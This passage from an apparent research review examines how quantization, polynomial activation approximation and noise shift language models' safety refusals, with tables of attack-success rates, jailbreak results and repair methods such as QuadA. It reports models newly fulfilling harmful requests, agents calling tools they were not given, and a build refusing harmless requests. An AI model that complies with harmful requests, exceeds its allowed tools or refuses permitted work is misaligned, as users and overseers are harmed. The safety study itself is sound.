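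Khan and Tiwari tested this account on Laya, a model with 421 million parameters that reads a text and a question and picks one of several options. They fitted the line on half of the items and predicted the flips on the other half. They measured each margin for the option the original model preferred, so a negative offset weakens that preference.

| Change to Laya | Slope c | Offset b | Predicted flips | Observed flips |
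|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rounding to 8 bits | 1.00 | −0.02 | 0.6% | 0.5% |
| Rounding to 4 bits | 1.01 | −0.43 | 4.2% | 5.4% |
| Rounding to 3 bits | 0.95 | −1.23 | 13.7% | 15.3% |
| Deleting the top 4 layers | 1.00 | −1.31 | 7.6% | 0.4% |
| Deleting the top 8 layers | 0.11 | −0.18 | 11.6% | 2.4% |

For rounding, the line predicts flips well, but its slope stays close to 1, so the margins shift more than they shrink. Part of the shift may arise because the margin after rounding is measured against whichever rival is now strongest, and with several rivals, noise is likely to raise at least one. Deleting eight layers shrinks the margins to about a tenth of their size, yet few decisions change. The reward-model results also give the linear account little support. Shewale and colleagues found shrinkage under one method, but allowing for shrinkage and an offset improved predictions in only 17 of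 their 30 combinations.

Small margins were a better guide than the line. In every type of change that Khan and Tiwari tested, the decisions that flipped tended to have smaller margins in the original. Laya also provides a real counterpart to the easy and hard test sets above. Only 4% of the items resembling its training data had a margin below 1, compared with 59% of 800 questions from public benchmarks. The same 4-bit build flipped 4.3% of decisions in the familiar set and 21.4% in the unfamiliar one. The original got only 37% of the unfamiliar questions right, so many of the flips in that set replaced one guess with another.

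*How Divergence Becomes Decision Flips in Compressed Language Models* (Almeida Felicio, 2026) predicts the flip rate from total variation, the amount of probability that compression moves from some options to others, and does not use margins. Across 802 compressed copies of 19 language models, the flip rate was close to the average total variation. In Laya this held for rounding on familiar items, where the median ratio of flips to total variation was 0.92. On the benchmark questions the ratio was 1.83, probably because the same movement of probability changes more decisions when many are near a tie. For layer deletion on familiar items, the ratio was 0.07.

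### More of the same mistakes

When a small error flips a decision because the top two options scored almost equally, the approximated model usually picks the second option, which the original model might have picked on a slightly different prompt. Approximation should therefore make the model's existing mistakes more frequent and produce few new kinds.

Jang, Yang and colleagues (2026) found this pattern in agents, which are language models that act by calling tools, in *Flat Score, Amplified Failures*. The agents handled simulated customer-service conversations for a telephone company. Over 456 conversations, the original Gemma-4-31B made 649 calls to tools that were not on its list, and a 4-bit version made 1,646. Nearly all of these calls were attempts to use the customer's tools, such as the airplane-mode switch on the customer's phone. Only three of the 4-bit version's 1,646 calls named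 a tool that the original had never wrongly called.

The share of tasks completed fell only from 66.7% to 65.4%, because the benchmark allowed ten failed calls per conversation and both versions often recovered. With a limit of two failures, the gap would have been 16.7 points. Qwen-3.6-27B rarely made this mistake at full precision, and the share of its calls with the mistake rose only from 0.38% to 0.47%.

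Jang and colleagues did not record token probabilities, so they could not check the margins directly. Another Gemma model made the mistake just as often at full precision, in 19.3% of its calls, but its number of wrong calls rose by only about 5% after quantization. A high failure rate in the original is therefore a warning sign, but it doesn't determine how much worse a build will be. If refusals follow the same pattern, most of the harmful requests that a build newly fulfils will be ones the original nearly fulfilled.

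### What the formula leaves out

The spread of errors varies between prompts, so a single σ cannot describe them all. Chang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Why Do Some Inputs Break Low-Bit LLM Quantization?*, compared 50 pairs of methods that round to 3 or 4 bits. Inputs with large errors under one method tended to have large errors under the other, with an average correlation of 0.82. Suppose σ is 1 for most prompts and 4 for one prompt in twenty. A refusal with a margin of 4 flips 0.003% of the time when σ is 1 and 16% of the time when σ is 4. Errors from polynomial approximations can be far more uneven, since they may grow enormously once a value leaves the fitted range. A σ measured on ordinary text would not reveal this.

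The errors also need not average to zero. Rounding is a deterministic function of the weights, as *Bits or permutations?* (2026) points out, so it can push many prompts in the same direction. If the mean error is μ, a refusal with margin m flips with probability

$$\Phi\!\left(-\frac{m+\mu}{\sigma}\right).$$

When the mean error is μ = −σ, refusals 2σ from the decision threshold flip 16% of the time, while compliant replies at the same distance flip only 0.13% of the time. Shewale and colleagues saw such one-sided effects when they gave reward models wrong answers written to be persuasive. Simple rounding produced 146 harmful flips and 54 helpful ones in four small models, while another 4-bit method produced 13 harmful and 41 helpful flips in two models from a different family. In *Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?*, Kaya (2026) traced shifts in refusals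 in two chat models to the specific rounding error, not just its size.

Xu, Kumarappan and Zhou (2026), in *Alignment Collapse Under KV Cache Quantization*, use the flip formula to explain why refusal sometimes collapses abruptly. If most of a model's refusals have similar margins, they all become vulnerable at about the same noise level. Reducing the attention cache of Gemma-2-9B from 3 bits to 2 raised the share of its refusals that turned into compliance from 0.8% to 91.8%. Similar margins could explain why the jump was sudden but not why it was so large, since zero-mean noise can flip at most half of the choices between two options. Either the errors mostly favoured compliance, or the replies could go wrong in more than one way.

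A reply involves many choices, one for each token. Lee, Park and colleagues observed in *Improving Conversational Abilities of Quantized Large Language Models via Direct Preference Alignment* (2024) that quantized chat models switched tokens where the top two were nearly tied, and that each switch altered the text that followed. If every token had a 0.1% chance of switching, a 200-token reply would have an 18% chance of at least one switch. Most switches might change only the wording, but refusal depends heavily on the first few tokens, so an early switch can change whether the whole reply counts as a refusal.

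Even at the first token, a simple noise model can underestimate how many decisions flip. Razan and Shivam (2026), whose results Kaya summarises, compared how real 4-bit rounding and random weight noise affect the margins of refusals. Rounding flipped more refusals than the noise model predicted, although the refusals that flipped were those with the smallest margins in the original model.

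## Experiments on approximate activations in chat models

The original Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct fulfilled one of 520 blunt harmful requests. When Zhang and colleagues approximated its activations, it fulfilled between a fifth and three fifths of them under most of the settings they tried. This conflicts with the margin theory, which predicts that approximation should rarely flip the refusal of such requests. Their study is the only systematic one of refusal under polynomial activations, and no other group appears to have repeated it.

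### Seven techniques on one model

Zhang and colleagues considered a company that approximates another developer's model and expects the model's refusals to survive. They kept the weights at 16 bits, so any change in behaviour came from approximating the activations.

Four of the seven techniques (Iron, BOLT, BumbleBee and NEXUS) are private-inference systems that replace non-linear functions with polynomials. The first three use multi-party computation, and NEXUS uses homomorphic encryption. TEAL sparsifies activations, so "25%" below means that it sets the smallest quarter of them to zero. SmoothQuant and OmniQuant round activations to 8 or 4 bits.

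The harmful requests came from AdvBench, a widely used list of 520 plainly worded instructions. A retrained classifier judged the replies, and perplexity on WikiText-2 was the only measure of usefulness.

| Change to Llama-3.1-8B | Perplexity | Attack success |
|---|---|---|
| None | 8.05 | 0.19% |
| Polynomials, Iron | 43.74 | 58.07% |
| Polynomials, BOLT | 15.81 | 35.76% |
| Polynomials, BumbleBee | 11.28 | 20.56% |
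| Polynomials, NEXUS | 12.93 | 21.15% |
| Sparsification, 10% | 8.05 | 5.00% |
| Sparsification, 25% | 8.09 | 28.85% |
| Sparsification, 50% | 8.57 | 57.12% |
| Sparsification, 90% | 206.47 | 0.02% |
| 8-bit activations, SmoothQuant | 9.56 | 41.92% |
| 4-bit activations, SmoothQuant | 10.35 | 55.19% |
| 8-bit activations, OmniQuant | 9.85 | 33.46% |
| 4-bit activations, OmniQuant | 10.79 | 47.11% |

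Zhang and colleagues conclude that approximation destroys safety before it destroys usefulness. Sparsification is their best evidence. At 25%, perplexity rises by half a per cent, yet the model fulfils 150 of the 520 requests. At 90% it can no longer write sensibly, so it is useless to attackers too. (The 0.02% must be a slip, since a single request is already 0.19%.)

The polynomial results support the conclusion much less strongly. Perplexity rises by 40% under BumbleBee, nearly doubles under BOLT and grows more than fivefold under Iron, and attack success rises in the same order. Anyone who checked perplexity would have noticed a problem. Polynomials can also be less damaging than this. Fan and colleagues fitted polynomials for Llama 3 that raised perplexity by only 1%, but they did not test refusal.

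### Noise in place of polynomials

Each layer of a language model contains a block that expands the incoming values e with one weight matrix, applies the activation function α, and shrinks the result with another matrix. Zhang and colleagues write it as

$$\mathrm{MLP}(e) = \alpha(eW_{\text{up}})\,W_{\text{down}},$$

and represent every approximation as two errors, one before each matrix:

$$\mathrm{MLP}^{\varepsilon}(e) = \big(\alpha((e+\varepsilon_{\text{up}})W_{\text{up}})+\varepsilon_{\text{down}}\big)W_{\text{down}}.$$

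They recorded these errors while the model processed ordinary instructions from the Alpaca dataset. A normal distribution fitted the errors before W_up well, and a Laplace distribution fitted those before W_down. For the private-inference systems they give "theoretical equivalent noise", which apparently means that they used random numbers from these distributions in place of the polynomials.

Such noise almost never produces a large error. The Laplace distribution for BOLT has a scale of 0.036, so the chance of an error larger than 1 is below one in a trillion. A polynomial can easily be off by more than 1 outside its fitted range. For an input of −12, the quadratic for ReLU gave 12.25 instead of 0. The experiment therefore could not have shown what happens when a harmful prompt pushes a value outside the fitted range.

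There is also a mismatch between the formulas and the model. Zhang and colleagues define the polynomial errors for GELU and for a normalisation step called LayerNorm, but Llama uses SiLU and a simpler step called RMSNorm. They do not explain how they carried the approximations over. Llama's block also has a third matrix, which their formula omits:

$$\big(\mathrm{SiLU}(eW_{\text{gate}})\odot eW_{\text{up}}\big)W_{\text{down}},$$

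where ⊙ multiplies matching entries. An error of 0.02 in SiLU becomes 0.2 where the other factor is 10, and vanishes where it is 0. Noise that ignores the other factor does not reproduce this pattern.

In the table, BumbleBee and 8-bit SmoothQuant have almost the same fitted noise, with standard deviations of 0.026 and 0.027 before W_up and scales of 0.018 and 0.019 before W_down. Yet attack success is twice as high under SmoothQuant, and perplexity is higher under BumbleBee. Either the size of the noise does not determine its effect, or the two rows come from different procedures. This is another reason I would treat the polynomial figures as rough estimates.

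### A chat model under real encryption

*HE-Guardrail* (Min, Lee and colleagues, 2026) directly tested refusal under encryption. It ran Llama-3-8B-Instruct under CKKS with much more accurate approximations, including a degree-127 polynomial for SiLU. The model was given 2,215 jailbreaks of six kinds, among them handwritten disguises, optimised suffixes and conversations that approach the harmful request gradually. The attack success rate averaged 11.0% across the six kinds and was highest for the conversations, at 16.3%.

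Min and colleagues did not report the same test without encryption, so these figures cannot show whether encryption changed the model's refusals. They also did not measure the quality of the model's ordinary replies. A low rate of harmful replies could therefore come from a damaged model, because a judge of harmfulness will usually rate gibberish as harmless.

They did compare encrypted and unencrypted versions of a related decision. A server that cannot read prompts cannot filter them in the usual way, so Min and colleagues built three filters that run under encryption. One is Llama Guard, a separate model with 8 billion parameters that classifies prompts. The margin m is its score for the token "safe" minus its score for "unsafe", and the server turns this into a switch:

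$$g = \frac{1+\mathrm{sgn}_{\text{poly}}(m)}{2},$$

where sgn_poly is a polynomial approximation of the sign function. When g is close to 1 the user receives the model's reply, and when it is close to 0 the user receives a fixed refusal. A polynomial cannot jump at zero, so a margin very near a tie can leave g somewhere in between.

The encrypted filters made the same decision as the unencrypted ones in 99.7% of cases. One filter, JBShield, reads the chat model's internal values, so the agreement is also some evidence that encryption preserved those values. Accurate polynomial approximations may therefore change few safety decisions, even on jailbreaks. But the 99.7% figure combines all three filters, and Min and colleagues do not say how many of the disagreements let a harmful prompt through.

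### Turning up the noise on ten models

Llama-3.1-8B was the only model that Zhang and colleagues tested with all seven techniques. To cover more models, they added artificial noise of increasing strength to ten models, separately before W_up and before W_down. Attack success typically rose to a peak, then fell steeply as perplexity rose sharply and the replies turned into strings such as "####". The table shows the peak for noise before W_up.

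| Model | Attack success, original | Attack success, peak | Perplexity, original | Perplexity, peak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 1.3% | 56.7% | 7.84 | 7.91 |
| Llama-2-13B | 0.0% | 47.9% | 7.07 | 8.05 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.2% | 69.2% | 8.05 | 14.79 |
| Phi-3-Mini | 0.0% | 82.6% | 6.71 | 24.79 |
| Phi-3.5-Mini | 0.8% | 79.5% | 6.86 | 21.43 |
| Mistral-7B | 34.6% | 73.2% | 6.13 | 6.40 |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 1.2% | 82.5% | 4.61 | 12.09 |
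| Zephyr-7B | 22.3% | 88.3% | 7.01 | 7.76 |
| Qwen2-7B | 0.4% | 52.2% | 8.46 | 14.01 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 0.0% | 37.5% | 5.74 | 5.81 |

Zhang and colleagues highlight the rise to 69% in Llama-3.1-8B and describe it as having "almost no impact on utility", although the model's perplexity rose by 84%. Llama-2-7B fits that description much better, since its perplexity rose by only 1%. Perplexity at the peak was at most 14% higher in five of the ten models and at least 66% higher in the other five.

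Eight models fulfilled more than half of the requests at their peak. Zero-mean noise added directly to the margin could not flip that many. But noise that averages zero where it enters a network can shift the average output. If a ReLU unit has an input of 0 and the noise is equally likely to be 0.1 or −0.1, its output is 0.1 or 0, which averages 0.05. Many such shifts could together push a model towards compliance.

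The prompt format may have exaggerated the effect. All ten models received the requests in one plain instruction template instead of the chat format each was trained on. Eight of the original models still refused almost everything, but the unfamiliar format could have narrowed the margin by which they refused, making it easier for approximation to turn refusal into compliance.

Zhang and colleagues also added the noise only from a given layer onwards. Attack success dropped sharply when they left the first few layers free of noise. These "sensitive layers", as they call them, were the first four in the Llama-2, Llama-3.1 and Phi models and the first five to seven in the others. An early error passes through every later layer, so it has more chance to grow. The noise also had the same absolute size in every layer, and may have been larger relative to the values in the early ones.

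To explain the loss of refusal, they compared Llama-2-7B's first-layer activations for harmful requests from AdvBench and harmless instructions from Alpaca. In a two-dimensional projection, the two groups were clearly separate without noise but overlapped with it. With noise, the average cosine similarity between harmful prompts, which is 1 for vectors pointing in the same direction, fell from 0.52 to 0.40. They infer that approximation moves harmful prompts into the region of harmless ones, where the model no longer classifies them as harmful.

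The overlap fits that account, but the fall in similarity is weak evidence for it. Independent noise makes any group of vectors less similar, and noise with 30% of the activations' squared length would lower the similarity from 0.52 to 0.40. A stronger test would be to move the activations back and check whether refusal returns.

### A second noise experiment

*Aligned but Fragile* (Liu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested activation noise on Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Qwen2-7B-Instruct. The two studies share an author, so this is not a fully independent check, but the design is better because Liu and colleagues measured accuracy on 11 standard tasks as well as perplexity, and scored each reply with three judges. They used requests from HarmBench, another collection of harmful prompts, and set the noise as a fraction of the activations' standard deviation.

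| Noise in Llama-3-8B | Perplexity | Task accuracy | HarmBench classifier | Llama Guard | Phrase matching |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8.28 | 67.8% | 10.7% | 8.3% | 13.3% |
| 0.05 | 9.58 | 65.0% | 14.2% | 12.0% | 16.5% |
| 0.08 | 12.32 | 60.6% | 20.3% | 19.3% | 23.7% |
| 0.10 | 15.90 | 56.9% | 25.7% | 37.3% | 31.5% |
| 0.12 | 22.33 | 51.8% | 23.3% | 62.7% | 56.0% |

The last three columns are attack success rates. Here refusal and usefulness decline together. Noise of 0.05 lowers task accuracy by 2.8 points and raises attack success, as measured by the HarmBench classifier, by 3.5 points. At a perplexity of about 15, attack success is 26% by the same classifier, compared with 69% in Zhang and colleagues' experiment on Llama-3.1. The two experiments differ in model version, requests, judge and position of the noise, so it is hard to say which difference accounts for the gap.

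The attack success rate for Qwen2-7B changed even less, rising from 29.7% to 33.9% at the strongest noise, while the model's task accuracy fell from 68.4% to 57.0%. In Zhang and colleagues' experiment, the attack success rate for the same model rose from 0.4% to 52.2%.

The judges agree fairly well until the model starts to break down. At a noise level of 0.12, attack success falls according to the HarmBench classifier but rises steeply according to Llama Guard and phrase matching. In an extreme case, a build of Qwen2-7B with 4-bit weights and activations and a perplexity of 3,232, attack success was 0% according to the HarmBench classifier, 72% according to Llama Guard and 100% according to phrase matching. The 0% is the sensible result, because a model in that state cannot usefully help anyone.

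Liu and colleagues also added noise to the weights of Llama-3-8B. At the strongest noise level, perplexity reached 20.8 and the attack success rate was 16.7%, as measured by the HarmBench classifier. Rounding the weights to 4 bits gave a higher attack success rate, 21.0%, at a perplexity of only 9.0, so here too rounding weakened refusal more than random noise did.

### QuadA

A company that approximates a model could retrain it afterwards to restore refusal, but Zhang and colleagues point out that many companies lack the data and computing power. In their method, QuadA, the original developer instead trains the model to keep refusing when noise is added to its activations.

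QuadA builds on direct preference optimization, or DPO, which trains a model on pairs of replies to the same prompt. For a prompt x with a preferred reply y_w and a rejected reply y_l, the main part of the loss is

$$-\log\,\mathrm{sigmoid}\!\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi^{\varepsilon}_{\theta}(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{0}(y_w\mid x)}-\beta\log\frac{\pi^{\varepsilon}_{\theta}(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_{0}(y_l\mid x)}\right).$$

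Here π_θ^ε is the probability that the model gives a reply while noise is present. On their project page, Zhang and colleagues take π₀ from the original model without noise. If the noise lowers the log-probability of a refusal by 5 and raises that of a harmful reply by 5, then with β = 0.1 the bracket equals −1 and the loss is 1.31. The loss would be 0.69 if the noise had no effect. Training reduces the loss by making the refusal likely again despite the noise.

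The noise goes only into the sensitive layers, at the strength that had produced the highest attack success. A second term in the loss,

$$-\lambda\,\mathbb{E}\big[\cos\big(f_1^{\varepsilon}(x_i),\,f_1^{\varepsilon}(x_j)\big)\big],$$

rewards the model for giving different training prompts similar first-layer activations f₁. Its purpose is to keep harmful prompts clustered together. Zhang and colleagues set λ to 0.5 and trained each model once through 73,900 examples from PKU-SafeRLHF, a dataset of human preferences about safety.

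Under noise, the ten models still fulfilled between 36% and 81% of harmful requests after ordinary DPO on the same data, but none fulfilled more than about 1% after QuadA. QuadA also worked against jailbreaks. A word-puzzle attack succeeded against Llama-3.1-8B 75.3% of the time before training, 58.4% after ordinary DPO and 0.2% after QuadA. Across all models and attacks, the highest success rate after QuadA was 10.4%.

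Zhang and colleagues then varied the location and strength of the training noise. Adding noise only to the later layers did little for safety. Adding it to all layers protected the model about as well as adding it to the sensitive ones, but raised perplexity substantially. When the training noise was just 10% stronger, the models fulfilled between 22% and 62% of harmful requests. Attack success on QuadA models stayed low across the whole range of test noise, but this sensitivity to training noise suggests the repair might fail if a real approximation produced errors of a different size. Zhang and colleagues do not reconcile the two findings.

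Zhang and colleagues also tested approximation with the same kinds of noise they used in training, so their results do not show how a repaired model would behave with BOLT's polynomials or SmoothQuant's rounding. They did not test for needless refusals either. A model that had learned to decline anything unusual would do well against both noise and word puzzles, and measuring its perplexity on Wikipedia would not reveal the problem.

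They describe the work required as two or three extra lines of code. A developer would also need to run a noise sweep to find the most harmful noise level, then do a full round of preference training. They give no running times for either step.

### Zeroth-order refinement

Liu and colleagues propose a cheaper repair that changes how the training algorithm finds its direction. Ordinary training computes the gradient of the loss, which gives the direction of steepest increase at the current weights. Zeroth-order training estimates a direction by trying out random changes. It picks a random direction v, measures the loss f a small distance r either side of the current weights θ, and computes

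$$g = \frac{f(\theta+rv)-f(\theta-rv)}{2r}\,v.$$

If r is 0.001 and the two losses are 2.03 and 2.01, the slope along v is 10, so the algorithm moves the weights opposite to v. Averaged over many random directions, these steps follow the gradient of the average loss in a neighbourhood of θ. The method therefore favours weights whose neighbours also have a low loss, and an approximated model is one of these neighbours.

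Liu and colleagues first gave each model 100 steps of ordinary safety training on 800 examples, then 10 zeroth-order steps. They prove that one zeroth-order step can narrow the gap between the loss with weight noise and the loss without it if ordinary training has already reached a point where the gradient is zero, which 100 steps may well not do.

In one version they updated only the layers where noise and rounding of the weights raised the safety loss most. These were layers 12, 24, 29 and 31 in Llama-3-8B and layers 11, 12 and 19 in Qwen2-7B. None of them is among the early layers that Zhang and colleagues found most sensitive to activation noise, so which layers are vulnerable may depend on whether the error enters through the weights or the activations.

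Most of the improvement came from the ordinary safety training. For Llama-3-8B with activation noise of 0.10, that training lowered the attack success rate, as measured by the HarmBench classifier, from 25.7% to 21.1%, and the zeroth-order steps lowered it further to 19.9%. With 4-bit weights and activations, the training lowered the rate from 25.7% to 14.7%, and the zeroth-order steps lowered it to 12.3%. These steps added 152 seconds to the 1,147 seconds of ordinary training and needed about a third of its peak memory.

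Gains of this size are hard to distinguish from chance differences between versions of a model. Liu and colleagues produced five versions of Llama-3-8B: one with ordinary safety training alone, one that added zeroth-order steps on every layer, and three that added those steps on different selections of layers. At full precision the five were almost identical, with perplexities of 9.41 to 9.42 and attack success rates of 6.7% to 7.0%. After rounding to 4-bit weights, their attack success rates ranged from 6.7% to 13.7%, and two of the four versions with zeroth-order steps did worse than the one without them.

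## Experiments that separate rounding error from random noise

Liu and colleagues found that random noise in a model's weights can weaken refusal, but they did not match the size of the noise to that of rounding error. In November 2026 Kaya compared the two at matched size on three small chat models. If a model responds in the same way to any disturbance as large as 4-bit rounding, random errors of that size should shift its behaviour in the same direction as the rounding does. If the pattern of the rounding errors matters, random errors should shift its behaviour in various directions, and two 4-bit builds of the same model may behave differently.

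### Earlier comparisons with noise

Gong, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *What Makes Quantization for Large Language Models Hard?*, had made a similar comparison for general performance. They added random errors to language models' weights and activations, matching the size of the errors from rounding to 8 bits, then tested how well the models predicted the last word of a passage. Noise and rounding did similar damage in the BLOOM models. Their effects differed in the LLaMA models, where the noise caused a significant loss in performance. The shape of the random distribution hardly mattered. Errors proportional to the values they disturbed did the least harm, while errors concentrated on small values almost destroyed performance.

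*Navigating the Safety Landscape* (Peng, Chen and colleagues, 2024) tested refusal by moving the weights of four chat models in random directions. Each model kept refusing blunt harmful requests until the change reached a certain size, and then refusal collapsed almost at once. The paper calls the stable region a "safety basin". The experiment moved the weights by up to half their size, whereas 4-bit rounding changes a typical weight matrix in Kaya's models by about 9%. Jailbreaks were less stable than refusals, and small random changes could make them fail much more often, although the Llama-2 test had only six prompts.

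### The paired design

Kaya tested Qwen2.5-3B, Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen3-4B. The main build of each uses simple 4-bit rounding in groups of 64 weights. Kaya ran each original model and its build on the same prompts, always taking the most probable next token and stopping after 128 tokens.

In the first of two settings, the model received 562 harmful requests with the start of a compliant reply already written, and Kaya measured how often it continued into harmful content. In the second, the model wrote its own reply from the beginning, in response to 400 jailbreaks that used tactics collected from real users.

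A larger chat model judged whether each reply did what the request asked, wholly or in part. For the main test, Kaya also labelled 400 pairs of replies by hand without knowing which replies came from the build. Kaya fixed each main test and its decision rule before collecting that test's data, but kept the plan in a private repository instead of a public registry.

Using the same prompts for both models separates a change in the overall rate from label churn. If, out of n prompts, b change from refusal to compliance and c change from compliance to refusal, then

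$$\text{shift} = \frac{b-c}{n}, \qquad \text{churn} = \frac{b+c}{n}.$$

Llama's 4-bit build fulfilled 13 jailbreaks that the original had not, and did not fulfil 54 that the original had. The shift is −41/400, or −10.3 points, and the churn is 67/400, or 16.8%. If rounding had no overall direction, each of the 67 changes would be equally likely to go either way, and a split this uneven would occur less than once in a million trials.

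### How much an 8-bit build changes

Kaya used 8-bit builds as a null, to show how much change to expect from a build that is practically equivalent to its original. These builds predicted ordinary replies almost exactly as well as the originals did. Yet when Kaya supplied the opening, only 8% of replies from Qwen2.5-3B, 35% from Llama-3.2-3B and 7% from Qwen3-4B were identical to the original's. The judge's label changed for 9.6%, 10.1% and 3.0% of prompts, in the same model order. The rate of harmful replies changed by +0.7, −1.2 and −1.2 points, and none of these changes was statistically significant.

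Running the original Qwen2.5-3B or Llama-3.2-3B twice on the same 100 prompts gave identical text every time, so the software did not cause the churn. Kaya attributes the churn to replies that were close to the boundary between complying and refusing.

At 4 bits the churn roughly doubled, to 18.0%, 18.5% and 8.0%. Random sampling causes about as much. Two sampled runs of the original Llama model disagreed on 18.9% of prompts, and a run of the original and a run of the 4-bit version disagreed on 19.4%. A changed label on one prompt is therefore poor evidence that quantization had any effect.

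*The Noise Floor of a Quantization Comparison* measured how often answers changed across 2,400 multiple-choice decisions. With the same weights, restarting the server, using different software or changing the batching altered up to 0.92% of answers. The 8-bit builds changed 0.9% to 2.1% of answers, and the 4-bit builds changed 3.5% to 5.8%.

### Two shifts in opposite directions

Quantizing to 4 bits made Qwen2.5-3B more compliant in one setting and Llama-3.2-3B less compliant in the other. The table gives the percentage-point change in the share of harmful or fulfilled requests.

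| Model | Opening supplied, judge | Opening supplied, human labels | Model's own opening, judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | +6.2 | +19.4 | −2.3 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.0 | +0.7 | −10.3 |
| Qwen3-4B | −1.6 | −4.0 | +3.8 |

For Qwen2.5-3B, the judge found harmful content in 18.0% of the original's replies and 24.2% of the build's. The human labels also show an increase, but their estimate of 19.4 points is very uncertain, with a 95% interval from 6.0 to 33.4. The 101 pairs in which the judge gave the two replies different labels contribute only 4.4 of those points. Most of the rest comes from 25 pairs that Kaya sampled from the 393 in which the judge had found neither reply harmful. Each sampled pair represents about 16 prompts, so a single pair can move the estimate by 2.8 points.

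Cutting replies off at 128 tokens also made labelling harder. About 85% of the 4-bit build's replies reached that limit, and many stopped just as they were beginning to comply. Kaya tended to count these as harmful, while the judge did not. Tripling the limit on 150 of the prompts did not remove the shift. Kaya was the only annotator, so nobody knows how often another person would have agreed.

Llama-3.2-3B fulfilled 45.0% of the jailbreaks at full precision and 34.8% at 4 bits. The 4-bit build also refused more harmless requests written in the style of jailbreaks (15.2%, compared with 9.5% at full precision), though this comparison was not part of the registered plan. Its refusals of plainly worded harmless requests barely changed. The 4-bit build seems to have become more likely to refuse requests written in that style, rather than better at recognising harm.

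The Qwen3-4B results show why Kaya used fresh prompts for the final test. On 200 exploratory jailbreaks, the 4-bit build complied 10.0 points more often than the original. On the 400 new ones, the difference fell to 3.8 points and was not significant after correction for multiple tests. Llama's compliance dropped by 14.5 points on the exploratory prompts and by 10.3 on the new ones, a smaller but still clear shift.

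Results from models this small may not carry over to larger ones. Peng and colleagues found that the safety basin widens with model size, which suggests that larger models might shift less.

### Mirrored, shuffled and random errors

To find out whether the pattern of the rounding errors mattered, Kaya built fake rounding errors of the same size. For a weight matrix W and its rounded version Ŵ, the real error is

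$$E = \hat{W} - W.$$

The three weights 0.70, −0.26 and 0.03 from the earlier example round to 0.70, −0.30 and 0, so their errors are 0, −0.04 and −0.03. The overall size of the error is the square root of the sum of their squares, which is 0.05. The table shows how each kind of control changes the weighted sum for inputs 2, 2 and 4.

| Build | Weights | Weighted sum |
|---|---|---|
| Original, W | 0.70, −0.26, 0.03 | 1.00 |
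| Real error, W + E | 0.70, −0.30, 0.00 | 0.80 |
| Mirrored error, W − E | 0.70, −0.22, 0.06 | 1.20 |
| Shuffled error | 0.66, −0.29, 0.03 | 0.86 |
| Random error of size 0.05 | 0.73, −0.26, 0.07 | 1.22 |
| Half the real error, W + E/2 | 0.70, −0.28, 0.015 | 0.90 |
| Twice the real error, W + 2E | 0.70, −0.34, −0.03 | 0.60 |

In the real models, Kaya shuffled the errors within each group of 64 weights and drew the random errors from a normal distribution, scaled to match the real error in each row of the matrix. Kaya made three builds of each kind for Qwen2.5-3B with a supplied opening and three of each for Llama-3.2-3B with its own opening. As a check, Kaya added the real error to the original weights, which closely reproduced both shifts.

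| Build | Shift in Qwen2.5-3B, opening supplied | Shift in Llama-3.2-3B, own opening |
|---|---|---|
| Real 4-bit build | +6.2 | −10.3 |
| Real error added to the original | +4.8 | −10.7 |
| Mirrored error | −3.0 | +3.7 |
| Shuffled errors | +2.7, −1.8, +0.9 | −7.3, −1.0, −6.0 |
| Gaussian errors | +2.0, +1.1, −2.5 | +6.5, +0.3, +0.8 |
| Half the real error | +2.7 | −5.8 |
| Twice the real error | +10.7 | −17.8 |

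The six shuffled and Gaussian errors produced an average shift of +0.4 points in Qwen2.5-3B and −1.1 in Llama-3.2-3B, neither distinguishable from zero. This is evidence against the idea that these models drift the same way under any disturbance of this size. Mirroring the real error reversed the estimated shift in both models. Neither mirrored result is significant by itself, but each differs clearly from the real build. In the flip formula, rounding gives the error in the margin a non-zero mean μ, and mirroring changes the sign of μ.

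The reversal is incomplete in Llama-3.2-3B. Writing s(E) for the shift caused by error E, the part that reverses with the sign and the part that does not are

$$\frac{s(E)-s(-E)}{2} = -7.0, \qquad \frac{s(E)+s(-E)}{2} = -3.3.$$

The shuffled errors also lowered Llama's compliance, by 4.8 points on average, nearly half the shift from the real rounding errors, while the Gaussian errors raised it by 2.5. Shuffling preserves each group's average error, which might explain some of the resemblance between the shuffled and real errors, but three builds of each kind are too few to tell.

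Six random errors also give only a rough estimate of how much a random error can change refusal. Their effects on Llama had a standard deviation of 5.0 points, so the shift from real rounding was less than two standard deviations from their mean, compared with nearly three for Qwen2.5-3B. Kaya's confidence intervals leave out this uncertainty because they resample the prompts but not the random errors. The experiment is good evidence that the direction of the shift depends on the specific error, but weaker evidence that real rounding moves refusal further than random errors usually do.

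### Half the error

Kaya multiplied the real error by factors from −1 (the mirrored build) to 2, and compliance changed almost linearly with the factor. Each increase of 1 in the factor made Qwen2.5-3B 4.6 points more compliant and Llama-3.2-3B 7.2 points less compliant.

With the error scaled to half its real size, Llama complied 5.8 points less often. Its average log-probability on the original model's replies to harmless prompts fell by only 0.005 nats per token, a 0.5% rise in perplexity that a routine check would probably miss. At full size, the drop was 0.038 nats, so halving the error removed almost 90% of the loss in log-probability but only nearly half of the shift in compliance.

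*How Divergence Becomes Decision Flips in Compressed Language Models* gives a reason to expect this. A small error shifts the margin in proportion to the size of the error. KL divergence, which measures how far the build's probabilities have moved from the original's, grows with the square of the error because it is at its minimum when nothing has changed. As errors get smaller, divergence therefore falls faster than the number of changed decisions.

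The same study found that, at the same divergence, compression and Gaussian weight noise changed about the same number of token choices, and that compression lowered margins about as often as it raised them. *One Model, Two Precisions* (Khan and T, 2026) also found little that was special about rounding. It used disagreement between an 8-bit copy of Qwen3-0.6B and a more disturbed copy to predict wrong answers. 4-bit rounding scored 0.550 and Gaussian noise of equal size averaged 0.597, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. These results fit with Kaya's if the size of an error largely determines how many decisions change, while its pattern determines whether refusals rise or fall.

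### Other 4-bit methods

Different quantization methods make different errors, so the pattern account predicts that they should produce different shifts. They did.

| Method | Bits per weight | Qwen2.5-3B, opening supplied | Llama-3.2-3B, own opening |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default rounding | 4.50 | +6.2 | −10.3 |
| AWQ | 4.50 | +4.8 | +1.0 |
| GPTQ | 4.50 | build failed | −5.2 |
| MXFP4, a 4-bit floating-point format | 4.25 | −0.7 | −16.0 |
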